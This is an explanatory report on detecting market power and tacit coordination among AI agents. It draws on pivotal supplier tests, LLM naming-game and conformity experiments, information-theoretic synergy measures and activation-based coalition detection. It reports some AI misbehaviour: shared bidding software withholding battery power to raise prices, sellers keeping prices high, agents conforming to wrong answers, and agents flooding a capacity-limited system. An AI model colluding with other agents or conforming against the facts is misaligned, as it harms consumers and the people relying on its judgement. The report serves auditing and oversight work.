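| 50 and 40 | 70 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 40 and 20 | 100 | 1.00 | No |
| 50, 40 and 30 | 40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 50, 40 and 20 | 50 | 0.50 | Yes |

No supplier is pivotal alone, because even if the largest withholds its capacity, the remaining 110 MW is enough to meet the 100 MW of demand. If the two largest both withhold, only 70 MW remains and 30 MW of demand goes unmet. The two therefore have this kind of market power jointly but not individually.

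PJM, which operates the grid in part of the eastern United States, uses a three-pivotal-supplier test. For each supplier, PJM checks whether the remaining suppliers could meet demand without that supplier and the two largest others. FERC (2024), the federal energy regulator, describes the test more briefly as a check of whether the three largest suppliers able to relieve an overloaded line are jointly necessary. If a supplier fails, PJM can cap its offer at a level based on its costs. In the example, even a supplier with 20 MW fails, because only 50 MW remains without it and the two largest suppliers. The market as a whole would pass only if demand fell to 40 MW, a quarter of total capacity.

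Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's generators have a total capacity of 157 MW. If the lines have no limits, no generator is pivotal alone, because the others can supply at least 115 MW without it and demand never exceeds 96 MW. No pair is pivotal when demand is 66 MW, but every pair is at 85 MW. Without any three, the remaining capacity is at most 42 MW, which is too little to meet demand, so all nine markets without line limits fail the three-supplier test. Yet markups in these markets were generally modest and didn't clearly rise with demand. In this simulation, the generators' power to raise prices together poorly predicted whether the programs would do so.

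### Errors in both directions

A joint test assumes that the named firms would act together but doesn't check whether they do. Holding back costs each of them money. If the suppliers with 50 and 40 MW both withdrew, either could earn a lot by returning while the other stayed out. Bushnell, Harvey and colleagues (2013), in *Report on the Appropriateness of the Three Pivotal Supplier Test*, add that the test gives too little weight to contracts. A generator that has already sold its output at a fixed price gains nothing on those sales when the market price rises.

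The test can often flag a market where most firms behave competitively, as it has in PJM. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, reports in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that three suppliers were jointly pivotal in the day-ahead market on 348 days in 2025, or 95% of the year, up from 181 days in 2024. The monitor attributes the rise to more days with very high demand. It still judged participants' behaviour competitive because the generators that set the price generally made offers at or close to their marginal costs, although a few offers were far higher. *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), also by Monitoring Analytics, reports competitive results in the energy market for the first nine months of 2026.

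Good behaviour under a rule doesn't prove that the rule is unnecessary. Around overloaded lines, PJM caps the offers of suppliers that fail a market-power test, and its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, believes that some of them would otherwise have raised prices significantly. In 2025, the generator setting the real-time price had local market power in 16% of cases. In about a sixth of those, it also charged a markup, which the monitor blames on flaws in how PJM applies the caps. The remaining cases, with no markup, could be false alarms or could show that the caps work.

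The test can also miss market power. Suppose the town also has an old oil plant with a capacity of 40 MW and a cost of €200 per MWh. The line and the oil plant can now supply 110 MW, so the local generator is no longer pivotal. But it can still bid €199, sell 30 MW and earn over €5,000 an hour, because the only alternative is the more expensive oil plant. A pivotal supplier test counts the oil plant's capacity without accounting for its cost.

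Bushnell and colleagues wrote their report for FERC, which had asked whether the three-supplier test used in California was too strict. They found no strong theoretical case for three suppliers over two. But in practice the stricter test partly makes up for ignoring costly competitors, and they saw no compelling reason to change it. They estimated that, under a two-supplier test, about half of the high-priced supply exposed to caps over five months of 2012 could have escaped them. Supply counted as high-priced if it was at least 20% above a reference price set at 110% of estimated cost.

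They also looked for a change in bidding at the point where a line failed one test but passed another. The three largest suppliers bid high more often than smaller ones, but their bids were only slightly higher on the lines with the least competition. This is weak evidence for any particular threshold. Suppliers may not have known when they were pivotal, and those that expected a cap had little reason to bid high.

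Caps can do harm if the regulator underestimates costs. For example, some plants can start only a limited number of times a year. If the cap ignores the value of saving a start for later, the operator may start the plant too often in early summer and have no starts left when demand peaks.

Grid operators in New York, New England and the Midwest instead check whether each supplier's offer exceeds a reference price by more than a set amount and whether it noticeably moves the market price. They cap the offer only if both are true. This approach takes account of competitors' costs and doesn't restrict a supplier that has market power but doesn't use it. But a supplier can raise its offer to just below the threshold, and several can do so at once.

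### Batteries that share software

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* studies Australian electricity markets, where Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic write the bids for two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. To separate a firm's own interest from a group's and rule out merely correlated behaviour, it examines moments when a battery held back power that its owner could have sold profitably.

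For each such moment, the study reruns the auction with the extra power on offer and calculates who gains and who loses. Suppose the owner would have earned $100 more, but the lower price would have cost other firms' batteries with the same software $125. Software that maximized only the owner's profit would have sold the power, but software that gave the other firms' profits a weight above 0.8 would have withheld it, since 0.8 × $125 = $100. The study estimates the weight that best explains many such choices. A weight of 0 means the software bids each battery for its owner's profit alone, and a weight of 1 means it treats all its clients as a single firm.

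The estimate is close to 1, but only where one supplier's software controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity near the market price during the evening peak. Below 30%, the study had enough data to detect the effect and found none. Above 70%, one owner usually dominated, so there were too few cases to test.

Two checks make a coincidence less likely. The study compared the real groups with 500 groups of batteries that used different software, matched on number and size, and none explained the bids as well. The method also found a weight of 1 between batteries with the same owner, as it should. One weakness is that the study has to estimate the value of stored electricity, because a battery that sells now can't sell the same electricity later. But errors in that estimate would have to be implausibly large to explain the result away.

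The study estimates that consumers paid about $5.5 million more a year, assuming nobody else would have bid differently. The amount is small, but a regulator that counted suppliers by owner would have missed the effect. The batteries behind the result belonged to an average of more than two separate firms in each interval, and 83% of the benefit to other batteries went to firms other than the one holding back. An ordinary pivotal supplier test would also treat these firms as independent.

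### From power stations to software agents

Pivotal supplier tests work for electricity because regulators know every power station's capacity, can measure demand, and can be fairly sure that customers have few substitutes for it within the next hour. A megawatt from one plant can replace a megawatt from another if the lines between them have spare capacity. The tests don't need to consider every possible coalition, as voting-style power indices do, because the largest suppliers are the obvious ones to check.

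Software agents often don't meet these conditions. Suppose a company uses five agents to answer customers, which can handle 50, 40, 30, 20 and 20 requests an hour, and 100 requests arrive. The numbers are the same as for the five power suppliers, so the two largest agents are jointly pivotal by the same calculation. But the company may be able to start more copies within minutes, which is impossible with power stations. It could also pass some requests to employees or leave them until tomorrow. The company then partly chooses demand and capacity, and the index changes with them. The answers are also not interchangeable if one agent handles difficult complaints much better than the rest.

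It is also unclear who counts as a supplier. If all five agents run on one provider's model, the provider can withdraw the full capacity of 160 requests at once, however independent the agents look. If only one agent has permission to issue refunds, it is pivotal for every refund, and adding copies of the other four doesn't change that.

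## Groups of agents that settle on the same choice

Agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices, even before they have seen one another's work. In one of Anthropic's experiments with Claude models, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their working copy of the code. All 18 had come online at the same moment to build a computer game. In another experiment, a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to create something impressive, over half the agents built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by following rays of light.

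Unlike two people given the same task, who differ in memory, training and taste, two agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the text they have received. If all of these match, the agents differ only in the random draw the model makes when it picks each word. If the model gives a name a 60% chance, about 18 of 30 copies will choose it without adjusting to one another.

Suppose a security team looks for coordination by flagging every pair of agents that makes the same unusual choice. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and the 18 that chose the same name would produce 153 flags. Unless some agents copied the name from their shared forum, all 153 would be false alarms, though each would look like strong evidence because two strangers would hardly ever both think of "mvp-game-loop".

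Longer texts raise the same difficulty. Researchers often use a program to turn each text into a list of numbers and score how similar the lists are, with 1 as the maximum. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used this method to compare answers to open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. They scored pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these passed the original study's threshold of 0.8. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so answering the same request does not explain all of the similarity.

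An auditor who used human variation as the baseline for AI agents would find coordination almost everywhere, including where there was none. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from people.

### Running the agents alone

A better baseline is how often the agents' choices match when each works alone. To measure this, the auditor runs each agent with the same model, settings, instructions and input as in the real system, but without access to the others. Only a difference from this baseline can be evidence that the agents influenced one another.

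A simple measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two agents picked at random gave the same answer. If mᵣ of N agents gave answer r, the rate is

A = Σᵣ (mᵣ/N) × (mᵣ − 1)/(N − 1).

Of Anthropic's 30 agents, 18 chose the same name. If the other 12 names were all different, the probability that two agents picked at random chose the same name is 18/30 × 17/29, or 0.35. If that probability were 0.40 for 30 agents that could read one another's messages, interaction would account for at most 0.05 of it.

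*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare 16 language models with 301 people. Each had to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. In one version, they only had to give a valid answer. In another, they were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and in a third, for differing from one. Each model's partner was a copy of itself.

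| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

With a reward for matching, the models agreed more than twice as often as people. But most of the models' agreement was there without the reward, which added 14 percentage points for the models and 17 for people. Because the models started closer to perfect agreement, their smaller gain closed a third of the remaining gap, while people closed a fifth. So an auditor who has the right baseline still has to choose how to measure the increase over it, since people gained more in percentage points and the models gained more as a share of the gap.

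The experiment also shows that agents can coordinate tacitly without contact. The models chose 1 in 5.8% of their answers when asked for any positive number, but in 78.8% when they had to match a partner, because 1 is an obvious number for two players to look for. If the auditor's isolated agents know that they have partners and that matching is rewarded, the baseline will include this kind of coordination, and subtracting the baseline will remove it from the result. It is therefore safer to run the agents alone twice, once with the partners mentioned and once without. The difference between these two runs measures coordination through expectations, and the difference between the run that mentions partners and the real system measures the effect of what the agents see of each other.

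Agreement below the baseline can also be evidence of coordination. Firms that divide up customers or take turns winning contracts coordinate by making different choices, so a detector that looks only for extra similarity would miss them. Anyone interpreting the sellers' matching prices in Anthropic's pricing trial must first compare them with a baseline, and the same applies to statistical measures of the information that agents' actions share.

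### Letters that become conventions

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agreement that does come from interaction. They had populations of 24 copies of one model play a naming game, in which players try to pick the same name for something. At each step, two random agents each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see both players' choices and the points from its last five encounters. The instructions described a two-player game and didn't mention a wider group, so no agent had a reason to seek agreement across the population.

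All four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama, still reached a state in which every agent used the same letter. Three of them did so by the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged.

When Flint Ashery and colleagues allowed all 26 letters, populations of Llama 3 agents settled on A because individual agents already favored it. In the isolation control, agents with an empty memory chose A far more often than any other letter. Agreement on A is therefore weak evidence of any effect of interaction, and the ten-letter list did not include A.

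### A group bias from unbiased agents

The result is harder to explain when individual agents have no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, consistent with chance. Yet all 40 populations of these agents settled on M.

The cause is how the agents respond to their history. After a match, an agent almost always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. These rules favor neither Q nor M, and the population is still evenly split in the second encounter. By the third, some agents have had two mismatches, and they don't treat the letters equally. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M picks M next 85% of the time. If the letters were treated equally, an agent with the same history but the letters swapped would pick Q 85% of the time, but it does so only 45%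 of the time.

The chance of choosing M, averaged over the most likely histories, is now 56%. This small lead is enough for the group to settle on M, because agents that meet M more often succeed with it more often and repeat it. The model already had this bias, but a test with an empty memory couldn't detect it.

The effect was not clear in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose populations settled on M in 26 runs and on Q in 14. If they had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time.

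In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how a model responds to every possible history of encounters and used the responses to simulate populations. This is practical because two words and five remembered encounters give at most 1,365 histories. The simulations closely matched groups of real language-model agents. An auditor can therefore predict a group's bias by testing agents one at a time, as long as the tests include histories as well as the first move.

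The 11 word pairs included socially sensitive ones. Interaction sometimes created a preference where a model had none, sometimes strengthened its initial preference and sometimes reversed it. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Beyond a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair.

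In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that such conventions arise spontaneously. They showed the instructions to 14 language models, and most identified both the type of game and repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. Language models' training data includes material on coordination games, so the agents may be reproducing that material.

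Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models they questioned all believed they faced a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, as would make sense with one partner, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. This is a good reply to the idea that agents follow a memorised script, although they may still have learned to adapt from their training data. For detecting coordination, the origin of the habit matters less than whether one agent's choice changes another's, and here it clearly did.

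### A thousand agents and one list

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported on a simpler experiment with much larger groups. The experiment comes from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* has since published.

Half the agents start with option k and half with option z. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the others' current options and chooses one to support. It has no memory, earns no reward and gets no instruction to agree. The researchers randomly swap the letters between steps to cancel out any bias toward one letter. Swapping does not work for "yes" and "no", because the models are too strongly biased toward "yes".

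A group counts as fully coordinated only if every agent holds the same option. With 50 agents and about ten turns each, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus achieved this in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

For nine of the ten models, one formula describes how agents choose. Let m be the lead of the first option, as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support it and 20 don't, m is 0.2. The chance that the next agent picks the first option is roughly

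P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. In the example, an agent with a β of 0 tosses a coin, one with a β of 1 joins the majority 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3 does so 77% of the time.

A lasting majority requires a β above 1, and unanimity requires a higher β. Even when all agents agree, each has a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing differently on its next turn. If all N agents take a turn, about N × e^(−2β) of them choose differently, which is fewer than one if β is above ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from a model of magnets.

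For most models, β falls as the group grows and eventually drops below the threshold. This critical group size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement at 1,000 agents was measured in only one run, so the evidence at that size is thin. More capable models generally had higher limits, and all ten models tested are now more than two years old, so current models may coordinate in larger groups.

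*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit comes from the difficulty of reading a long list. When 75% of the list supported one option, agents picked it every time, whatever the group size. Only narrow majorities became harder to read as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences in performance on simple counting tasks across models or list lengths, but an agent that can count when asked may not do so unprompted. If the reading explanation is right, showing agents the total for each option instead of a list might raise the limit considerably.

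When 50 agents start evenly split and end up agreeing, the agreement can't come from a shared default, especially when the letters are swapped at random. The agents are adjusting to each other, though in a very basic way, since an agent can copy the majority without predicting how anyone will react.

### The smallest group that can change a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured coalitional power directly. They started with a population in which every agent remembered only one letter, then introduced agents that always played the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest number of these committed agents that converts the rest. They counted a convention as overturned once 95% of recent encounters ended in a match, and for most models this had to happen within 30 rounds.

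| Model | Populations that chose M on their own (of 40) | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In the Llama 3 population of 48, one agent that insists on M can convert the whole group when everyone else uses Q. Converting the group from M to Q takes six agents that insist on Q. A lone agent has the same abilities and meets partners at the same rate in both cases. It has far more power in the first case only because the others already lean towards M.

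The number alone can mislead. Llama 3.1 populations abandon Q even without committed agents. If an auditor added one agent committed to M to a population using Q and saw everyone switch, the agent would look extremely powerful even though it wasn't pivotal. Measuring power therefore requires a run with no committed agents, just as measuring agreement requires the isolated run.

In the Llama 3 population that uses M, each of the six committed agents is pivotal, because five aren't enough to change the convention. If a seventh joins, none of them is pivotal, although the group is as powerful as before. Blocking a convention is also much easier than imposing one. A single agent that never changes its letter can prevent unanimity, but it can take 16 such agents, two-thirds of the population, to establish a new convention.

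Committed agents have power because they don't adjust while everyone else does, even though they have no extra votes or special position. The Gemini sellers in Lee's markets similarly kept prices up by rarely responding when other sellers undercut them.

These thresholds are less precise than they look. Most come from ten runs, and Llama 3's from three runs with a larger population and a shorter memory. A group that fails within 30 rounds might succeed later. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with people that found a critical mass of about 25%.

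### From letters to choices that matter

An agent loses nothing by giving up the letter Q, so these results may not apply to choices with consequences. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the list experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them on political and social issues. They added a term for the model's own preference, h:

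P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

An agent with an h of 0.2 is undecided when the opinion it dislikes leads by 20 percentage points. If β is high and h is small, a group can stay stuck on an opinion that its members would not have reached from an even start. By the researchers' formula, this can happen with a β of 2 when h is below about 0.27.

Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split consistently moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents that favoured "biological sex classification" to a group of 50, the group switched to that opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Temporarily adding stubborn agents could cause a lasting switch in Gemma groups for more than 60%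 of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

So strong preferences protect a group, but weak ones often don't. However, the agents only had to state an opinion, without memory or arguments to draw on, and their answers had no consequences, so the study is better evidence about sensitive topics than about high-stakes choices.

Agents can also conform when a question has a correct answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related study that gave models easy visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third. The models were always right when alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had given them. Anthropic found a similar weakness in simulated decisions about hiring, investment and property. Four agents each held some of the facts, and the facts they had in common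 pointed to the wrong option. After discussion, groups using most Claude models chose the right option in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups using Mythos 5, a more capable model, chose it in about 85% of cases.

De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That is plausible if agents are rewarded for agreeing, as in the naming game, where an agent that abandons the convention immediately loses points. In a market, rewards can make coordination harder, because a seller that undercuts a cartel gains at first. The number of agents needed to change an agreed letter in the naming game is therefore weak evidence of how many sellers it takes to bring down a high price.

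When agents do better by choosing differently, copies of one model may do badly even without influencing each other. Ballestero and colleagues calculate an example with two employers that each use an AI agent to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one agent relies on CVs and the other on cover letters, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If both rely on the same source, the share is 69%. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they all flooded it with requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

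## Measuring shared information between agents

An agreement rate misses two firms that take turns winning contracts, although anyone who knows what one firm did can work out what the other did. Mutual information measures this kind of predictability, whether agents match each other or do the opposite. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

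where p(x, y) is the probability of seeing x and y together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. The unit is the bit, which is the information in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose two agents each choose "high" half of the time. If they always match, or always differ, their mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 75% of the time, it is 0.19 bits, and if they match half of the time, it is zero.

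### A guessing game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this idea to test whether agents that can't communicate behave as more than a collection of individuals. Each group had ten agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that tried to name numbers adding up to a hidden target. Every round, each agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, then learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know how many others were playing.

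The website for Riedl (2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, which is too high. A group of identical agents will swing between these totals forever, but a group in which five guess 5 and five guess 6 will win. Human groups solve the game by settling into different roles.

Riedl tested three versions of the instructions, each on 200 groups of agents. All three versions told the agents to start from a binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The plain version added nothing else. The persona version also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third version kept the personas and asked each agent to consider what roles the others might be playing and to adjust its guess to complement the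 group. One agent given this version wrote that its guess of 8 would cover the lower end if others guessed 9 or 10.

The third version therefore explicitly calls for tacit coordination. This makes it a useful check on the method, because a good coordination detector should respond to it.

### Information that no single agent carries

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several variables carry together but none carries alone. The standard example is the exclusive-or rule. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and the result is 1 if their choices differ.

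| First agent | Second agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only one agent's choice still has a 50% chance of guessing the result, so each choice alone provides 0 bits of information about the result. The two choices together provide 1 bit.

Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source, two unique parts are each available from only one source, and synergy is available only from both together:

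I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn
I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁
I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

In the exclusive-or example, synergy is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. If both agents always copied the result, redundancy would be 1 bit and the other parts would be zero.

Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns, so they have to define one separately, usually redundancy. A common definition is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that some of the properties researchers want from a redundancy measure contradict each other and that no measure is best for every purpose.

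### Two tests and two ways of shuffling

Riedl applied the decomposition to time-delayed mutual information, which measures how well the present predicts the future. For each pair of agents, the sources were their two current guesses and the target was their two guesses in the next round. Riedl subtracted an equal share of the group's target number from each guess, then recorded the result only as high or low to keep the number of possible outcomes small. A group's score was the median synergy of its 45 pairs.

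A second test, the practical criterion, compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t (the total minus the target), and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess. The score is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

Because the criterion adds up the agents' contributions, it counts any overlap between them more than once, as Rosas, Mediano and colleagues noted when they introduced it in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). If ten agents all make the same choice and each one perfectly predicts a next error worth 1 bit, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, even though the group is as predictable as it could be. A negative score is therefore not evidence that agents act separately.

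Positive scores can arise by chance, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, which keeps each round's total the same but destroys any lasting role, such as always guessing low. The other cuts the game into two-round blocks and puts them in random order, which breaks about half of the links between consecutive rounds. A group's result is significant if few of its shuffled versions score as high as the original data.

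### What the instructions changed

The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions, but several of the information measures did. Riedl also calculated how much information three agents' current guesses together provide about the group's next error, and how much of that information the third agent's guess adds to what the most informative pair provides.

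| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the next error | No | No | Yes |
| Third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly | No | No |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance were at work, so smaller values are stronger evidence.

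Riedl concludes that asking agents to think about one another turns a loose crowd into a stable group with complementary roles. The third row supports the claim of stability. Simpler evidence, which doesn't depend on information theory, supports the claim about roles. When agents had personas, those in the same group differed more consistently in how high they guessed, or in how their guesses changed over time. These differences were more consistent still when the agents were also asked to think about one another. Some of this may come from the personas alone, since an agent playing a cautious person might guess low whatever it expects the others to do.

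Evidence for synergy, however, was weakest on both tests in the groups that had been asked to coordinate, although Riedl's website describes those groups as having strong capacity for synergy. The instruction increased the information that agents shared about the group's next error, but a third agent added nothing to what a pair already revealed. Riedl's explanation is that the agents couldn't see one another, so each adjusted to the same feedback about the total.

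The results for individual groups are also weak on the practical criterion. Only 3.5% of groups were significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. A test that pools the groups is still highly significant, which can happen if many groups score slightly above their shuffled versions.

Synergy alone did not predict success either. Groups were more likely to win if they had both high synergy and high redundancy in the first ten rounds, which fits the idea that a team needs a common goal as well as different contributions. Groups using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60% to 75% of their games, but the pooled test of the practical criterion was not significant (p = 0.66). A different test on the same games was positive for two of the three sets of instructions.

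### Synergy between agents that never interact

Reordering the rounds tests whether the past helps to predict the future, but the past can help even if no agent responds to another. Suppose two agents have no contact, and each repeats its previous choice 90% of the time. Each agent's current choice then carries 0.53 bits about its own next choice and nothing about the other's. The two current choices together carry 1.06 bits about the next pair.

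If redundancy is defined as the smaller of the two individual amounts, it is 0.53 bits here, although the agents have nothing in common. The three equations then give zero for both unique parts and 0.53 bits for synergy. The redundancy measure Riedl used for the main results gives the same answer. Shuffling the blocks breaks about half of the links between rounds, which weakens the agents' habits in the data. The real data would therefore tend to score higher than the shuffled data, and two agents that only follow their own habits would appear to coordinate.

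The equations imply that overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy. The data fix the quantities on the left, so each extra bit of redundancy takes a bit from each unique part and adds a bit to synergy. This contradicts Riedl's reason for calling the smaller-amount definition conservative, which is that it tends to overestimate redundancy and so underestimate synergy.

A better null model is a group of agents that follow the feedback but don't coordinate. Riedl built one in which every agent runs the same mechanical binary search. Such groups win only if the target is divisible by the number of agents. Riedl then removed these agents' behaviour from the data and repeated the pair test, sorting guesses into three levels instead of two.

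| What Riedl removed from the data | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady trend over time | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.000003 | p = 0.99 |
| The behaviour of mechanical searchers | p = 0.999 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

The choice of baseline reversed the result. Riedl prefers the mechanical searchers as the baseline because they isolate what agents do beyond following the feedback, which is the right comparison for detecting tacit coordination. With this baseline, only the groups asked to coordinate pass, as expected. But a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence when the paper reports dozens of tests, and Riedl's main results with two levels don't show the same pattern.

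Finding synergy is not surprising. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated random systems and found that synergy outweighs redundancy in almost all large ones. Among systems of eight variables with bell-shaped distributions, they needed more than a thousand draws to find one exception. They don't know whether real systems are as lopsided, but simply adding results together can create synergy. If two agents each toss a coin and someone counts the heads, you need to know both results to be sure of the total.

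Riedl and Rosas argue that the decomposition makes claims about a group being "more than the sum of its parts" precise enough to test. They accept that simpler measures are often more practical, and that the analyst has to choose what counts as a part, which outcome to predict and over what period. In an audit, the agents' owner could dispute these choices.

### Splitting a group at its weakest link

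Riedl's tests use what agents do, whereas *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) uses their activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. The paper defines a coalition as a subset of agents whose activations depend more on one another than on those of the remaining agents. This definition is narrower than that of a group that acts, or could act, together.

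The method measures the mutual information between the activations of every pair of agents and treats the results as the strengths of links in a network. It then looks for the split that cuts through the least. Suppose four agents have these links, in bits:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |

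Separating A and B from C and D cuts four links of 0.1, or 0.4 in total. Minimising this total alone could favour splitting off a single agent with few links, so the method divides the total by the combined link strength of the agents on each side and adds the two results. Each agent's links add up to 1, so each pair has a combined strength of 2 and the split scores 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. Separating A from the other three scores 1/1 + 1/3 = 1.33, and separating A and C from B and D scores 1.8.

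With many agents there are too many splits to try them all, so Berg and colleagues use an approximation from spectral graph theory. They divide the strength of each link by the square root of the product of its two agents' total strengths, and subtract the resulting table from one with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. They then calculate the new table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that are only scaled when multiplied by the table. The eigenvector with the second-smallest scaling factor gives each agent a number, and the agents with positive numbers go on one side. Here the numbers are proportional to 1, 1, −1 and −1, so A and B form one coalition and C and D the other. Repeating the procedure within each side can reveal smaller groups.

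The procedure returns a split even if the agents don't form separate groups. If every link were 0.3, every split into two pairs would be equally good. An auditor therefore also has to divide the average link within the two sides by the average link between them. This ratio is 8 in the example and 1 when all links are equal.

For the same reason, the method can't detect a group in which everyone coordinates equally with everyone else. Bailey and Schneider (2026), in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition*, tested an earlier use of the same split on simulated oscillators. The split became uninformative when all the oscillators moved in perfect step, and the share of mutual information crossing it stayed well above zero even when the oscillators had no connection.

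### Twelve agents with shared targets

Berg and colleagues first trained 12 small neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. The networks formed three groups of four, each containing two pairs. Networks earned more when their group chose the same action, plus a bonus when their pair did. After 20,000 rounds, the first split kept all three groups intact in four of five runs, and further splits recovered all six pairs in every run.

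In another test, two agents swapped groups partway through training. Rewards dipped and then returned to their old level, so later rewards showed no sign of the swap. The split identified the new groups in all five runs.

The researchers also tested for false positives. They trained 12 agents separately, each to copy one of three fixed rules, with no reward for matching one another. Agents with the same rule chose the same action 98.4% of the time when given the same input, and two standard methods that group agents by behaviour reported three perfect coalitions. The researchers then gave each agent its own random input and examined the activations. Links within each side of the split were almost equal to links across it, with a ratio of 1.01, and the method found none of the three groups.

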